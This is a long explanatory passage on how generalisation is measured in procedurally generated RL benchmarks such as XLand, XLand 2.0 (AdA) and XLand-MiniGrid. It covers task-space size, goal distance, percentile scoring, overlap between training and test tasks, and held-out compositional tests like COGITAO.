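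DeepMind's task spaces are much larger still. According to *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, XLand 2.0 allows at least 10⁴⁰ distinct tasks. This order-of-magnitude estimate assumes 4 shapes, 3 colours, 7 predicates, at most 5 production rules with up to 3 products each, 7 ways of hiding information and at most 20 objects in the scene.

Four shapes in three colours make 12 objects. A condition combines one of seven predicates with two objects, so it has 7 × 12 × 12 = 1,008 versions. Each rule also has three products, which can be chosen in 12³ = 1,728 ways, making about 1.7 million possible rules. A list of five such rules has about 1.6 × 10³¹ versions, without counting the choice of goal or the objects placed on the floor.

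Stooke and colleagues analysed the size of the original XLand's task space more formally, counting worlds and games separately. A world is the terrain with the starting positions of its objects and players, and a game consists of the players' goals.

An algorithm called Wave Function Collapse generates the terrain. It picks a cell, randomly chooses a piece of terrain for it, such as a flat floor or a ramp, and then updates which pieces can go in the remaining cells, so that neighbouring pieces fit together. It repeats this until the grid is full.

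Stooke and colleagues wanted to count only usable terrain, in which at least half of the area is connected and the player cannot leave this part by an irreversible step. An exact count was too hard, so they estimated a lower bound:

1. Take every second tile in each direction. For a 9 by 9 world this gives a 5 by 5 grid.
2. Assign one of six heights to each of these tiles. There are 6²⁵ ways to do this, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁹.
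3. Check whether a player could get from every tile to every other one. In 200,000 random samples, this was true about 0.07 per cent of the time.
4. Fill the gaps with ramps, flat tiles and pillars. This is always possible if the check succeeds, so each successful assignment of heights corresponds to at least one usable world.

Stooke and colleagues report more than 10¹⁶ different terrains of this size, after correcting for rotations and reflections. That figure looks slightly high, because the numbers above give about 2 × 10¹⁶ before the correction and about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ after dividing by the eight symmetries. This method counts only some of the usable worlds, so the real number may still be far larger. The paper's upper bound is about 10¹⁴⁰.

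When counting games, Stooke and colleagues treat two goals as different only if they reward different states, because goals that look different can be equivalent. For example, "see a purple sphere or do not see a purple sphere" and "hold a yellow cube or do not hold a yellow cube" both always give a reward.

Their theorem assumes that a player can satisfy each simple predicate independently of the others, apart from its own negation. Let a be the number of available predicates, including negations, o the number of options in a goal, c the number of predicates in each option and n the number of players. The number of different games is then at least

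(1/n!) × [(1/o!) × ∏ C(a/2 − i·c, c) × 2ᶜ]ⁿ

where the product ∏ runs over i = 1 to o. The term C(a/2 − i·c, c) chooses fresh predicates for each option, and 2ᶜ decides which of them to negate. Dividing by o! and n! removes duplicates that differ only in the order of the options or players. The upper bound is C(a, c) to the power n·o.

Stooke and colleagues report more than 10³⁷ games for two players, with 200 predicates and three options of three predicates each. The formulas printed in their theorem give fewer, between about 2 × 10³⁴ and 5 × 10³⁶, though the space is still vast.

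Changing colours accounts for very little of this total, unlike in XLand-MiniGrid. XLand has only three object colours, which can be swapped consistently in six ways. Dividing the lower bound by six still leaves more than 10³³ games. There are so many games because a goal can combine up to nine conditions, chosen from about 200.

### How far apart two goals are

A count gives no indication of how much the tasks differ, so Stooke and colleagues also defined a distance between goals. They describe each state of the world by a list of predicates that are true or false. The distance between two goals g and h is the fraction of these predicate states that one goal rewards and the other does not:

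distance(g, h) = (number of predicate states where the rewards differ) / (number of all predicate states)

Two predicates, such as φ₁ for "the player is near a purple sphere" and φ₂ for "the player is near a yellow sphere", give four predicate states if every combination of true and false can occur.

| φ₁ | φ₂ | Goal φ₁ | Goal φ₂ | Goal φ₁ AND φ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 1 | 1 | 1 |
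| true | false | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| false | true | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| false | false | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The goals φ₁ and φ₂ give different rewards in two of the four states, so their distance is 1/2. The goals φ₁ and (φ₁ AND φ₂) differ in only one state, so their distance is 1/4. Two goals have distance 0 when they reward the same states, and distance 1 when their rewards differ in every state. The distance between two games is the average distance between the corresponding players' goals.

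This distance has a serious weakness as a measure of how different two tasks are for an agent. Going to a purple sphere and going to a yellow one require essentially the same skill, yet these goals are 1/2 apart, the same distance as any two unrelated single predicates, such as "be near a purple sphere" and "see the opponent".

Goals separated by a small distance can also require very different behaviour. Suppose two goals both involve holding a purple sphere near a yellow cube, but one requires that the opponent can see the player and the other that it cannot. Each goal rewards a different one of the eight predicate states, so they disagree on two states and the distance is 2/8 = 1/4. That is half the distance between the purple-sphere and yellow-sphere goals, although here the player must stay in view for one goal and hide for the other.

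Stooke and colleagues later use the distance to keep validation tasks apart from test tasks. A minimum distance between two goals ensures that their rewards differ, but does not guarantee that they need different skills.

### What smoothness means

XLand's designers wanted a smooth task space, meaning one in which small changes to a task have small effects, so that training could move gradually from one kind of task to another. In mathematical terms, a property is Lipschitz if its values for any two tasks differ by at most a fixed constant times the distance between those tasks.

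One such property is a game's exploration difficulty, κ, which is the fraction of predicate states in which no player receives a reward. In hide and seek, one player or the other always gets a reward, so κ = 0. In a game where both players want a yellow pyramid near a yellow sphere, κ = 1/2.

If one player's goal changes by a distance δ, κ changes by at most δ. The proof is short: κ can change only through states in which that player's reward has changed, and these make up a fraction δ of the total. (Stooke and colleagues state the bound for the distance between whole games. Because that distance is an average over the players, the bound needs an extra factor equal to the number of players.)

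A similar result can be proved for competitiveness. Among states in which at least one player gets a reward, competitiveness is the share in which some other player does not. If one goal changes by δ, competitiveness changes by at most δ/(1 − κ). This limit is useful when rewards are common. But if only one state in a hundred rewards anyone, a change of δ = 0.01 could in principle turn a fully cooperative game into a fully competitive one.

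The evidence for terrain comes from an experiment in which Stooke and colleagues edited each of a set of 9 by 9 worlds up to 30 times by moving tiles or changing floor heights. They then compared the change in terrain with the change in the lengths of the shortest paths. The change in path lengths stayed below a straight line when plotted against the change in terrain, which suggests that terrain is smooth too. However, a few edits were sometimes enough to change a world considerably.

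These results show that XLand contains a great many different reward functions and that certain numerical properties vary gradually between them, but not that an agent's performance does. The measure of exploration difficulty, κ, does not depend on the terrain. If the only goal is to be near a purple sphere, κ is 1/2 whether the sphere is at the player's feet or on a high ledge that the player can reach only by moving another object. The theorems also do not cover learning, so a policy that does well at one goal may still fail at a nearby one.

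### Large spaces and random samples

Stooke and colleagues also prove that a game's competitiveness can take almost any value. Any two-player game can be brought to a chosen level by changing which states its goals reward, and only the number of states limits which levels are possible.

Random sampling covers little of this range. Stooke and colleagues drew 1,000 random games with one, two or three options, and none were fully competitive or fully cooperative. They also measured balance, which is how cooperative a game can become if the colours in its goals are swapped. In the random games, balance and competitiveness were strongly correlated, and no game was both fully competitive and fully balanced. Such games do exist, such as a version of capture the flag in which the players try to get a black cube onto floors of different colours.

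Stooke and colleagues used a local search to find the missing games, editing a game step by step until it had the desired values. For their evaluation games, they divided the range of competitiveness and balance into sections and took the same number of games from each. They also removed games in which the agent's reward did not depend on its actions.

The Adaptive Agents Team expected most random tasks in XLand 2.0 to be too hard or too easy for an agent to learn much from, so it filtered them during training. XLand-MiniGrid's generator discards exact repeats but has no comparable search or filter, so how often a given structure appears in a benchmark depends on the generator's built-in probabilities.

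## Tests on new tasks from the same generator

Researchers most often test generalisation in these task spaces with a random split, training an agent on some of a generator's tasks and testing it on others. How much a good score shows about generalisation depends on how they compute the score and how they keep the training and test tasks separate.

### Averages and percentiles

Suppose two agents each attempt ten test tasks, with scores between 0 and 1.

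| | Scores | Mean | 20th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1.0 on seven tasks, 0 on three | 0.70 | 0 |
| Agent B | 0.6 on all ten | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Agent A has the better mean but fails completely on three tasks. The 20th percentile score is the score an agent reaches or exceeds on 80 per cent of the tasks. Agent A scores above 0 on only 70 per cent of them, so its 20th percentile score is 0.

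Nikulin and colleagues advise researchers to compare algorithms by this score because easy tasks dominate the mean. Even XLand-MiniGrid's high setting includes some very simple tasks, and an agent can raise its mean considerably by solving only these.

The 20th percentile score stays at 0 until the agent earns some reward on about 80 per cent of the tasks, so it doesn't change when an agent goes from solving 10 per cent to solving 75 per cent. If more than a fifth of the tasks in a collection were impossible, even a perfect agent would score 0. Reporting several percentiles, or the mean and the 20th percentile together, is therefore safer.

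### How XLand puts tasks on one scale

A player in XLand earns reward for every moment its goal is satisfied, and trials in XLand 2.0 last 10 to 40 seconds, depending on the task. An easy task with a long trial can therefore yield far more reward than a hard task with a short one, so a plain average would mostly reflect the high-reward tasks. Stooke and colleagues addressed this problem in the original XLand by dividing the reward on each task by an estimate of what the best agents known could earn on it, then reporting percentiles of the results.

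*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* obtains its estimate from AdA itself:

1. Fine-tune a version of AdA on the test tasks, meaning that it continues training on the very tasks that are supposed to be new.
2. For each task, take the highest reward that this version earns in the last trial of an episode, with any number of trials up to 13. This is the normaliser.
3. Give the agent under test an episode of k trials and divide its reward in trial k by the normaliser.

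If the fine-tuned version earns 200 on a task and the agent under test earns 50 when it has only one trial, the agent's score for k = 1 is 0.25. If the agent earns 150 in the third of three trials, its score for k = 3 is 0.75. The score for k = 1 measures zero-shot generalisation, and the increase at higher k measures few-shot adaptation.

A score of 1 means that the agent did as well as a copy fine-tuned on the test tasks, which may be well short of the best possible play. If the fine-tuned copy misses a better solution, the normaliser is too low and every agent's score is too high. Scores can exceed 1, because of noise or because the agent being tested is better than the fine-tuned copy.

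XLand-MiniGrid does not normalise scores this way. Even a perfect agent earns less on a task with many reactions, so a low 20th percentile score is partly due to long tasks.

### The RL² baseline in XLand-MiniGrid

Nikulin and colleagues trained their RL² agent separately on each of the four benchmarks, using 13 by 13 grids with four rooms. They used five training seeds and 10 billion steps, and tested the agent on 4,096 tasks. For each task they summed the reward over 25 trials, so the score could approach 25 but not reach it.

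This total does not separate first attempts from later ones. An agent that fails five times while it works out the rules and then earns 0.9 in each of the other 20 trials gets a total of 18. An agent that earns 0.72 in every trial also gets 18, but it has shown no adaptation. AdA's last-trial score would distinguish the two agents.

Nikulin and colleagues report their results as learning curves, without a table of final scores. They describe performance as far from optimal, especially at the 20th percentile.

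*XLand-MiniGrid-R4-13x13-direction-sweep-v0* (2024), a public training log on the experiment-tracking service Weights & Biases, gives numbers for a separate run of the library's training script. The run used one seed and 10 billion steps on the high benchmark, and took about four hours on a single graphics processor. The log's summary lists three unlabelled values, 0, 3.756 and 0, which are most likely the 20th percentile, mean and median of the total reward over 25 trials. If so, 3.756 must be the mean, because rewards are never negative and a mean of 0 would make all three values 0.

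A median of 0 means that on at least half of the tasks, the agent earned nothing in any of its 25 trials. The mean alone, about 0.15 per trial, doesn't show this, because an agent that earned about that much on every task would have the same mean.

The log also makes it possible to separate how often the agent succeeded from how quickly. An episode of 25 full-length trials lasts 25 × 507 = 12,675 steps, and the average episode in the log apparently lasted 10,815, because successful trials end early. Let n be the average number of successes per episode and t the average step at which they came. Then

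n × (1 − 0.9 × t/507) = 3.756

n × (507 − t) = 12,675 − 10,815 = 1,860

The solution is n ≈ 4.5 and t ≈ 97. So the agent succeeded in about 18 per cent of trials, and when it succeeded, it needed about a fifth of the available time. Its low score came mainly from tasks it never solved, and much less from slow solutions.

### A hundred times more training

Nikulin and colleagues also trained the agent on the high benchmark for one trillion steps, a hundred times as many as in the main experiment, with three seeds. They report that the library can collect this much experience in under two days on several graphics processors. Performance was still well short of optimal, and they concluded that more experience alone was not enough to improve the baseline significantly.

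The cause may be the agent as much as the tasks. The baseline's memory is a GRU, a fairly simple recurrent network. When DeepMind's researchers compared memory designs of matched size in XLand 2.0, a plain GRU failed to adapt. Adding attention, which lets a network use information from particular earlier moments, recovered most of the performance of a Transformer. AdA also had a curriculum that selected suitable training tasks, whereas the baseline drew its tasks at random. This particular agent stopped improving in the trillion-step run, but a different agent with the same amount of experience might do much better.

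### Were the evaluation tasks new?

Nikulin and colleagues do not describe separating training tasks from evaluation tasks in these experiments. The library has a function that splits a benchmark in two, with 80 per cent for training in the example, but they do not report using it in the main experiment. They did exclude tasks from training in their experiment with left-out goal types.

If both sets came from the same million rulesets, many of the evaluation tasks would also have turned up in training. The settings in the log show how many. Each of 16,384 parallel grids keeps one task for 12,800 steps, enough for about 25 full-length trials, and then receives another. After 48 rounds, the agent has had just over 10 billion steps and

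48 × 16,384 = 786,432

tasks. With random draws from a million rulesets, the chance that a given one comes up at least once is 1 − e^(−0.786), or about 54 per cent. With the same settings, a trillion steps would bring up each ruleset about 78 times.

This overlap could only have helped the agent, so the conclusion that it performed poorly still holds. The overlap also makes the trillion-step result more striking, because the agent may have been failing at tasks it had practised dozens of times. A high score would be harder to interpret, though memorising is unlikely to explain much after 10 billion steps, when the agent has met most tasks once or not at all and the objects start in new places every time. Still, the curves measure performance on the training distribution, so they can't give a generalisation gap.

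In one of the paper's side experiments, an agent was trained on 65,536 tasks from the medium benchmark and tested on 1,024 new ones. The agent could see the goal and the rules. It solved simple tasks, though not optimally, and its 20th percentile score was close to zero.

*Memory or a Clock?* separates its training and test maps more carefully. It uses 64 maps for training, 32 for choosing which version of the agent to keep and 64 for the reported score, and leaves a further group unused. To remove duplicates within and between the groups, it compares a digital fingerprint of each starting state, which covers the grid, the agent's position and heading, and whatever the agent carries. It also reports that a policy acting at random succeeds on 14.1 per cent of the test maps, so a trained agent's score is evidence of learning only if it is higher than that. The maps differ in layout, so the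 paper tests agents only on new layouts.

### AdA on 1,000 unseen tasks

DeepMind's test of AdA separates training and test tasks much more clearly. The researchers drew 1,000 test tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks. They used rejection sampling, discarding and redrawing any task whose game (its goal together with its production rules) could also occur in the training set. The test terrain was also new.

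The single-player agent had trained for 100 billion steps on tasks drawn from a pool of 25 billion. Each training episode had between one and six trials. Test episodes had 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 or 13 trials.

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* plots AdA's zero-shot scores without giving numbers and compares them with those of an agent trained only on single-trial episodes. The two agents did equally well on the first attempt, so learning to use several trials had not made AdA worse when it had only one.

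AdA improved with more trials on over 80 per cent of the test tasks. The largest gain came from adding a second trial. The agent kept improving at 8 and 13 trials, although it had never had more than 6 in training, so what it had learned about using experience carried over to longer episodes.

Agents with the same training schedule did not keep improving beyond 13 trials. When the researchers raised the maximum in training to 24 trials and lengthened the memory to match, agents continued to adapt in episodes of more than half an hour. The longer training episodes made more difference than the longer memory, which brought no benefit on its own because nothing in training had required it.

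Part of the improvement may come from remembering where the objects are, since XLand 2.0 returns them to the same places after every trial. Agents could also improve by learning which objects react, and the share of tasks with an improvement does not distinguish between the two.

The team trained another agent for two-player tasks in which both players share a goal, and it adapted on almost 90 per cent of its 1,000 test tasks. In 216 of these, a single player could in principle reach the goal alone. On those 216 tasks, two copies of AdA did far better than one copy with a partner that acted at random, even though the researchers let AdA play each role in turn with the random partner and counted the better result. This suggests that the two copies were sharing the work.

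The researchers compared Transformers with between 6 million and 265 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Larger networks scored higher, and size mattered more when the agent had several trials. Longer memory had a similar effect. The gains from size were largest at the low percentiles, on the tasks where smaller agents did worst, so a median would have hidden some of them.

Making the network larger did not help by itself, however. In the two-player setting, a 265-million-parameter network trained from scratch did much worse than one with 23 million. It overtook the smaller network only when it spent its first 4 billion steps learning partly by imitating a trained teacher (distillation). As with the RL² baseline, a low score on new tasks may reflect the training method more than the difficulty of generalising to them.

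### Results from 2025 and 2026

*XLand-100B* (June 2024), which presents a large dataset of recorded learning histories, described the high benchmark as still unsolved and used the medium one for its data. Later work has mostly used the easier benchmarks or small selections of tasks, and there is no agreed protocol that would make the scores comparable.

*Yes, Q-learning Helps Offline In-Context RL* (2025) tests agents that learn only from recordings of other agents and then adapt to new tasks without changing their weights. On the trivial benchmark, the best method earned an average of 0.45 in the last trial, compared with 0.21 for Algorithm Distillation, which trains a Transformer to imitate the way the recorded agents improved. The other two methods earned 0.43 and 0.39. Standard deviations over four seeds were as high as 0.05, so all three methods clearly beat Algorithm Distillation,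 but their order is uncertain.

A score of 0.45 is low for tasks that only require the agent to find the right object or objects among a few. But the agents learned from only 1 per cent of the available data, which included just the first third of one learning history for each ruleset. The early part of a history presumably contains few examples of good play, which particularly handicaps a method that learns by imitation. These figures are also averages, so we cannot tell from them how many tasks the agents failed completely.

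*Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* randomly holds out 100,000 of the million rulesets in each benchmark for evaluation and trains on the other 900,000. It uses the trivial and small benchmarks with four or six rooms. Its agent trains only on proposed goals and never receives the benchmark's own rewards. On the unseen rulesets, it explored and adapted better than agents trained from scratch and agents trained with DIAYN, an earlier method that rewards an agent for acquiring a range of distinct behaviours. Besides having unseen rulesets, the evaluation tasks reward the agent for reaching the benchmark's goals, which training did not.

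Other studies use the same benchmarks for different purposes:

| Work | Test tasks | Relation to the training tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Nikulin and colleagues, main experiment | 4,096 from each benchmark | no separation described |
| *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* | 100,000 each from trivial and small | different rulesets |
| *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* | 20 each from small, medium and high | the same tasks |

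Protocols vary considerably even on well-known benchmarks. *No Regrets* (2024), a study of curricula, trains on the three-million-task version of the high benchmark and measures return on rulesets kept out of training. *ARM-FM* (2025), which uses language models to write more informative rewards, takes the first 1,000 tasks of the medium benchmark.

*State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* helps to interpret tests of generalisation to new tasks, although it does not include such a test. It sorts 60 tasks into four families and measures how well agents learn each task by training on it directly, in a single 9 by 9 room. Both an ordinary agent and one that also learned to describe its own situation solved the easiest family, in which the goal object is already on the grid. Both did very poorly on the hardest family, in which the agent has to line up two objects to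 make something before it can make or use the goal object. The pyramid task appears to belong to this family, since the agent must put the pyramid next to the square before there is a red ball.

So an agent can fail at a task like this even after practising it directly with ten different seeds. An agent that fails at a new task of this kind may generalise poorly, or it may never have learned to solve such tasks in training, because it gets no reward until the whole sequence is complete. In the second case, its scores on training tasks and new tasks would both be low, so the generalisation gap would be small.

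### What a random split can establish

A random sample of test tasks supports a conclusion about all the tasks the generator makes, in the proportions in which it makes them. The statistical error is small. If an agent improves on 80 per cent of 1,000 randomly drawn tasks, the standard error is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 0.013

so the true share is very probably between 77.5 and 82.5 per cent. AdA's result is therefore good evidence of broad competence in XLand 2.0, and its separation of games rules out the simplest explanation, that the agent had memorised what to do in each one.

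The sample is much less informative about rare tasks. By the earlier rough estimate, about one tree in 1,100 in XLand-MiniGrid's high setting has all 14 rules. A random set of 4,096 tasks would contain about four such tasks, and an agent could fail all four without visibly changing its mean or 20th percentile score.

A new task also doesn't have to be very different from the old ones. In a training set of 900,000 rulesets from the trivial benchmark, about 64,000 tasks have the form "hold object X" if the generator picks each of the 14 goal types equally often. There are 70 possible objects, so "hold the red ball" comes up roughly 900 times. A test task with the same goal counts as new if one of the three distractors is different.

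DeepMind's rejection sampling is stricter because it compares only the goal and rules, ignoring any other objects present. But it excludes a test game only if the goal and all the rules match those of a training game. A test game that shares its goal and four of its five rules with a training game is still allowed. All five rules may even have occurred in training, as long as they did not all occur together with that goal.

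The parts of a test game have almost certainly appeared in training. AdA's training pool had 500,000 games, each with a chain of one to four useful rules. At an average of 2.5 per game, that is about 1.25 million useful rules. There are only about 1,000 possible conditions for a rule, so each condition appears more than 1,200 times on average, not counting dead-end rules.

AdA's test mostly measures combinatorial interpolation, on new terrain. This is still demanding when the rules are hidden, because the agent has to experiment to find out what the objects do in each new game. But every type of goal and condition was available in training, so the test cannot show how AdA would cope with a new type.

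## Tests on kinds of task left out of training

Researchers can keep a kind of task out of training only if the generator lets them choose the parts of a task, and many generators do not.

### What a random seed cannot control

The Procgen games are typical of the benchmarks that Kirk and colleagues criticise for offering only a random seed. A researcher can choose how many levels the agent trains on, but not how the test levels differ from the training levels. If an agent fails on 30 per cent of the test levels, the researcher can't easily tell what those levels have in common, such as long corridors or many enemies. To find out, the researcher would have to label the levels afterwards or work through the generator's code.

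The survey gives two examples of better designs. In Obstacle Tower, a program generates the floor plans but the researcher controls the visual features. In MiniHack, the researcher can describe any part of a level and leave the rest to the generator. The survey lists MiniGrid among environments that offer only a seed, while BabyAI and XLand combine random generation with factors the researcher can set.

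The criticism also mostly does not apply to XLand-MiniGrid. Its generator works from a seed, but every ruleset it produces is a readable row of numbers. A researcher can therefore remove all tasks with a certain goal ID after generation and know exactly what the agent has not practised. The researcher still has to choose a difference between training and test tasks that matters to the agent.

Kirk and colleagues expect some differences between training and test tasks to be much harder for agents than others. They distinguish factors with a natural order, such as the number of rules, from factors without one, such as the type of goal. An agent trained with two rules and with four will probably cope with three. New combinations of familiar values should be harder, and values beyond the trained range, such as six rules, harder still. They expect a new value of an unordered factor, such as a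 new type of goal, to be hardest. For the harder cases, they think an agent will need something beyond standard reinforcement learning, such as prior knowledge or the ability to adapt during the test. RL² agents are designed to adapt in this way.

### Left-out goal types in XLand-MiniGrid

Nikulin and colleagues ran a test with new types of goal. They split the tasks by goal type instead of at random because they wanted the test tasks to be more novel. The experiment went as follows:

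1. From each of the four benchmarks, they kept only the tasks whose goal was AgentHold, AgentNear or TileNear. This left about 300,000 training tasks out of a million.
2. They trained the RL² agent with the same settings as in their main experiment, but with three training seeds instead of five.
3. During training, they tested the agent on 4,096 of the tasks they had removed and added up its reward over 25 trials of each.

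On all four benchmarks, the agent did much worse on the withheld goal types than on the training tasks. The gap was large even on the trivial benchmark, which has no production rules. Nikulin and colleagues show the gap in learning curves but do not report it as a number.

They removed some goal types from training but no rule types. They think removing some rule types too would probably widen the gap, but it would also shrink the training set, so it might require the benchmarks with three million tasks.

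### What was new about the withheld goals

The withheld goals differ from the trained ones to very different degrees.

| Withheld goals | Types | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| AgentNearUp, -Right, -Down, -Left | 4 | the object has to be on a particular side of the agent |
| TileNearUp, -Right, -Down, -Left | 4 | one object has to be on a particular side of the other |
| AgentOnTile | 1 | the agent has to stand on something |
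| AgentOnPosition, TileOnPosition | 2 | the place on the grid matters |

Eight of the 11 withheld types are directional versions of trained goals, and their share of the test tasks may be higher than 8/11. The generator picks each available goal type equally often. If it used all 14 types, the three trained types would make up 3/14 of each benchmark, or about 214,000 tasks. If it used only the 11 types that involve holding or being near something, the trained types would make up 3/11, or about 273,000 tasks, which is closer to the reported 300,000. In that case, every test task would have a directional goal.

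Directional goals can mislead an agent trained without them, because an object that gives no reward when approached may still be the right one. The goal is hidden, so the agent has to find it by trial and error. If the goal is AgentNear(red ball) and the agent walks up to a blue key without getting a reward, it can rule out the key for the rest of the episode. If the goal is AgentNearUp(red ball), the ball has to be directly above the agent. The agent may walk up to the ball from the left, get no reward and wrongly rule out the ball. An agent that learned to search more efficiently in training may make this mistake more readily.

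The search also takes longer. A trivial task with a one-object goal has four objects on the grid, so there are four possible AgentNear goals but 16 directional ones. A trivial task with a two-object goal has five objects, which gives ten possible pairs for a TileNear goal and 40 arrangements if the side matters. A lucky success may not help much, because an agent that remembers the object but not the side, and approaches from a random side next time, will be right only a quarter of the time.

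The agent may also have trouble telling direction, because its view turns with it. If it is not given its heading, it has to work out which way is up on the grid from the walls and doors.

The four benchmarks differed in whether agents had met direction during training. The training tasks in the small, medium and high benchmarks kept directional production rules, so agents sometimes had to put one object on a particular side of another to make something. Nothing in the trivial benchmark's training tasks depended on direction. Its test may therefore have been the least familiar of the four, even though its tasks were the simplest, which makes its large gap less surprising.

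### What could explain the gap

A total score over 25 trials is consistent with several explanations. The agent may never try other sides of an object, or it may succeed by luck without working out what earned the reward. Or it may work this out but be unable to tell which way is up. Scores for individual trials would narrow down the explanations. An agent that never tries other sides would hardly ever succeed, while one that succeeds only by luck would have a few scattered successes and not improve over the episode.

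The withheld tasks may be harder. Kirk and colleagues caution that test tasks from a different distribution may be easier or harder than the training tasks, so the gap may reflect difficulty as well as generalisation. If an agent trained on directional goals also scored badly on them, much of the gap would come from their difficulty. The agent in the main experiment trained on every goal type in the benchmarks, but Nikulin and colleagues report its scores only for whole benchmarks, not for each goal type.

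Another useful comparison would be new tasks with familiar goals, because part of the gap could come from the agent remembering its training tasks. The agent draws about 786,000 tasks during training, so with a pool of 300,000 it practises each one 2.6 times on average, with the objects in new places in every trial. Memory is therefore unlikely to explain much of a large gap, though the experiment does not rule it out.

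The experiment is good evidence that this agent's skill at bringing things together did not carry over well to goals that also specify a side or a place. It is weaker evidence about the agent's general ability to adapt, because training gave the agent good reason to learn that the side does not matter for a goal. At test time, the only sign that this had changed was the missing reward.

### XLand's test set

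Stooke and colleagues tested their agents on a much wider range of tasks, but these were closer in kind to the training tasks. They combined generated worlds and games into 1,678 pairs. An agent played each pair with seven different co-players, which makes

1,678 × 7 = 11,746

test tasks. One co-player never moved and one acted at random. The other five were agents from earlier phases of the project, and Stooke and colleagues kept them out of training.

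The games had two or three players. Each goal had at most three options, with at most three predicates in each, and a game used no more than six different predicates. These limits kept the games simple enough for a person to understand quickly.

Stooke and colleagues trained several agents at once and used scores on a separate validation set of 2,900 pairs to decide which agents to copy and which to replace. A high validation score could therefore partly reflect this selection, so they reported results on the test set.

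The paper gives two descriptions of how the researchers separated the validation and test sets. According to the main text, the validation set leaves out all games and worlds within a certain distance of the test set. The appendix describes a simpler procedure, in which they made one collection of games with no duplicates and split it between the two sets. Neither passage gives a minimum distance.

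According to the appendix, the generator rejected a training game only if it matched a test or validation game, and a training world only if it matched a test or validation world. Training tasks therefore had to differ from the test tasks, but they could still be similar to them.

Suppose a test goal requires φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ to be true, and a training goal requires φ₁, φ₂ and φ₄. If the four predicates can vary freely, they have 16 possible states. Each goal is met in two of these states, and one state meets both, so there are two states in which exactly one goal is met. The distance between the goals is therefore 2/16, or 1/8, and the rule allowed this training goal.

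However, the rule was stricter than the uniqueness check in XLand-MiniGrid in one respect. Two XLand games also counted as a match if swapping object colours turned one into the other, so a recoloured training game could not count as new.

Stooke and colleagues trained five generations of agents, each of which learned partly from the best agent of the generation before. The final agent did much better than the best agent of the second generation:

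| Measure on the test set | Second generation | Final agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with any reward | 91% | 95% |
| Normalised score, 10th percentile | 23% | 82% |
| Normalised score, median | 79% | 112% |

A score of 100 per cent means an agent did as well as the best combination of agents that Stooke and colleagues had trained, so a new agent can score higher. The final agent scored at least 82 per cent on nine-tenths of the tasks.

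The researchers concluded that even a person could not solve the test tasks on which the agent earned no reward. Most of these tasks required the agent to make its opponent hold an object or stand on a particular floor. In one, a fault in the physics simulation had put an object out of reach.

Earning some reward on a task is weak evidence of competence, because a single rewarded moment in a two-minute trial is enough. The second-generation agent earned some reward on 91 per cent of the tasks but still scored poorly on many of them. The final agent's 10th-percentile score is much better evidence that it was competent across most of the test set.

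This result is evidence that the agent understood new games built from familiar predicates, but not that it could handle a predicate it had never practised. Training tasks came from much the same procedure as the evaluation tasks, except that a filter removed those too easy or too hard for the agent at the time. The agent was also given its goal, whereas the agent in XLand-MiniGrid had to discover what to do by trial and error.

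### New combinations and longer ones

Some splits are stricter than a random one but do not require an entirely new type of part. In one design, the agent trains on every part but not on certain combinations of them. Kirk and colleagues call the ability to handle these combinations systematicity, a term from research on language. Productivity is the ability to handle something longer or larger than anything in training.

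In XLand-MiniGrid, a test of systematicity could use a goal type and a rule type that the agent has practised separately but never in the same task. A test of productivity could require four reactions in a row after training with at most three.

Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues (2026), in *COGITAO*, trace their test of this kind to SCAN, a dataset Lake and Baroni published in 2018. In SCAN, a model turns written commands into sequences of actions, and the test commands combine familiar words in new ways or are longer than those in training. Later researchers reached good scores with special architectures, extra training data or meta-learning, but have not agreed on which method is best.

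COGITAO poses the problem on coloured grids. It has 28 transformations, such as moving, rotating or mirroring an object, and can apply several in a row. The model receives a grid and a list of labels that name the transformations in order, and has to produce the resulting grid. A prediction counts as correct only if every cell is right. The models learn from correct answers, without reinforcement learning, and no agent moves around in the grid.

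Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues compared four models with about a million parameters each. For each experiment, they trained the models on 100,000 examples and tested them on 1,000 familiar and 1,000 unfamiliar ones. Each score in the table is the best that any of the four models achieved, so the two scores in a row may come from different models.

| Trained on | Tested on | Best score on familiar kind | Best score on new kind |
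|---|---|---|---|
| single transformations and some pairs | other pairs | 81.0% | 0.1% |
| some pairs only | other pairs | 79.0% | 0.1% |
| single transformations and pairs | sequences of three | 84.1% | 8.3% |
| grids with 1–2 objects | grids with 3–4 objects | 99.5% | 90.1% |

The models handled extra objects well but failed almost completely on new pairs of transformations, even though they had been trained on every transformation and the labels identified the right ones. Sometimes a model applied a transformation from its training instead of the one in the label. More examples and longer training did not improve generalisation, and larger models helped little. Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues saw similar failures when they gave a version of the task to large language models.

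The models could not combine what they had learned, even though they did not have to explore, find their way or discover the rules. Those difficulties are common explanations for why agents fail, but they cannot explain these results. An agent in XLand-MiniGrid could fail on a new combination for the same reason as these models, although unlike them it can try something else in the next trial.

Oddly, the models did better on sequences of three than on new pairs, possibly because some of the longer sequences were not really new. For example, mirroring an object twice and then moving it up has the same effect as just moving it up.

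### Checking that a withheld combination is new

Capone (2026) found this problem in his own test set in *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward*. His experiment uses two networks. The "speaker" receives worked examples of a hidden grid transformation and sends a message of eight symbols. The "executor" receives only the message and a new grid, and must produce the correct output. Each transformation consists of up to three operations, such as rotating, recolouring or letting objects fall.

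Capone withheld 212 pairs of operations and 300 sequences of three from training, then compared each one with everything the networks had practised. The training examples included rotated, reflected and recoloured versions, and different sequences can have the same effect, so only 6 of the 212 pairs and 100 of the 300 sequences produced a transformation new to the networks. A score on all the withheld pairs would have mostly measured performance on familiar transformations, so Capone used the 100 new sequences of three instead.

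On these held-out sequences of three, the executor produced a completely correct grid in 15.8 per cent of cases when the speaker learned only from reward, and in 19.1 per cent when the speaker also received the executor's error signal, which shows how to change the message. This tests new combinations but not greater length, because training included other sequences of three.

The experiment involves reinforcement learning, since the reward-trained speaker learns only from whether the executor succeeded. But it is much simpler than a gridworld task, because the speaker sends a single message and does not have to move or plan ahead.

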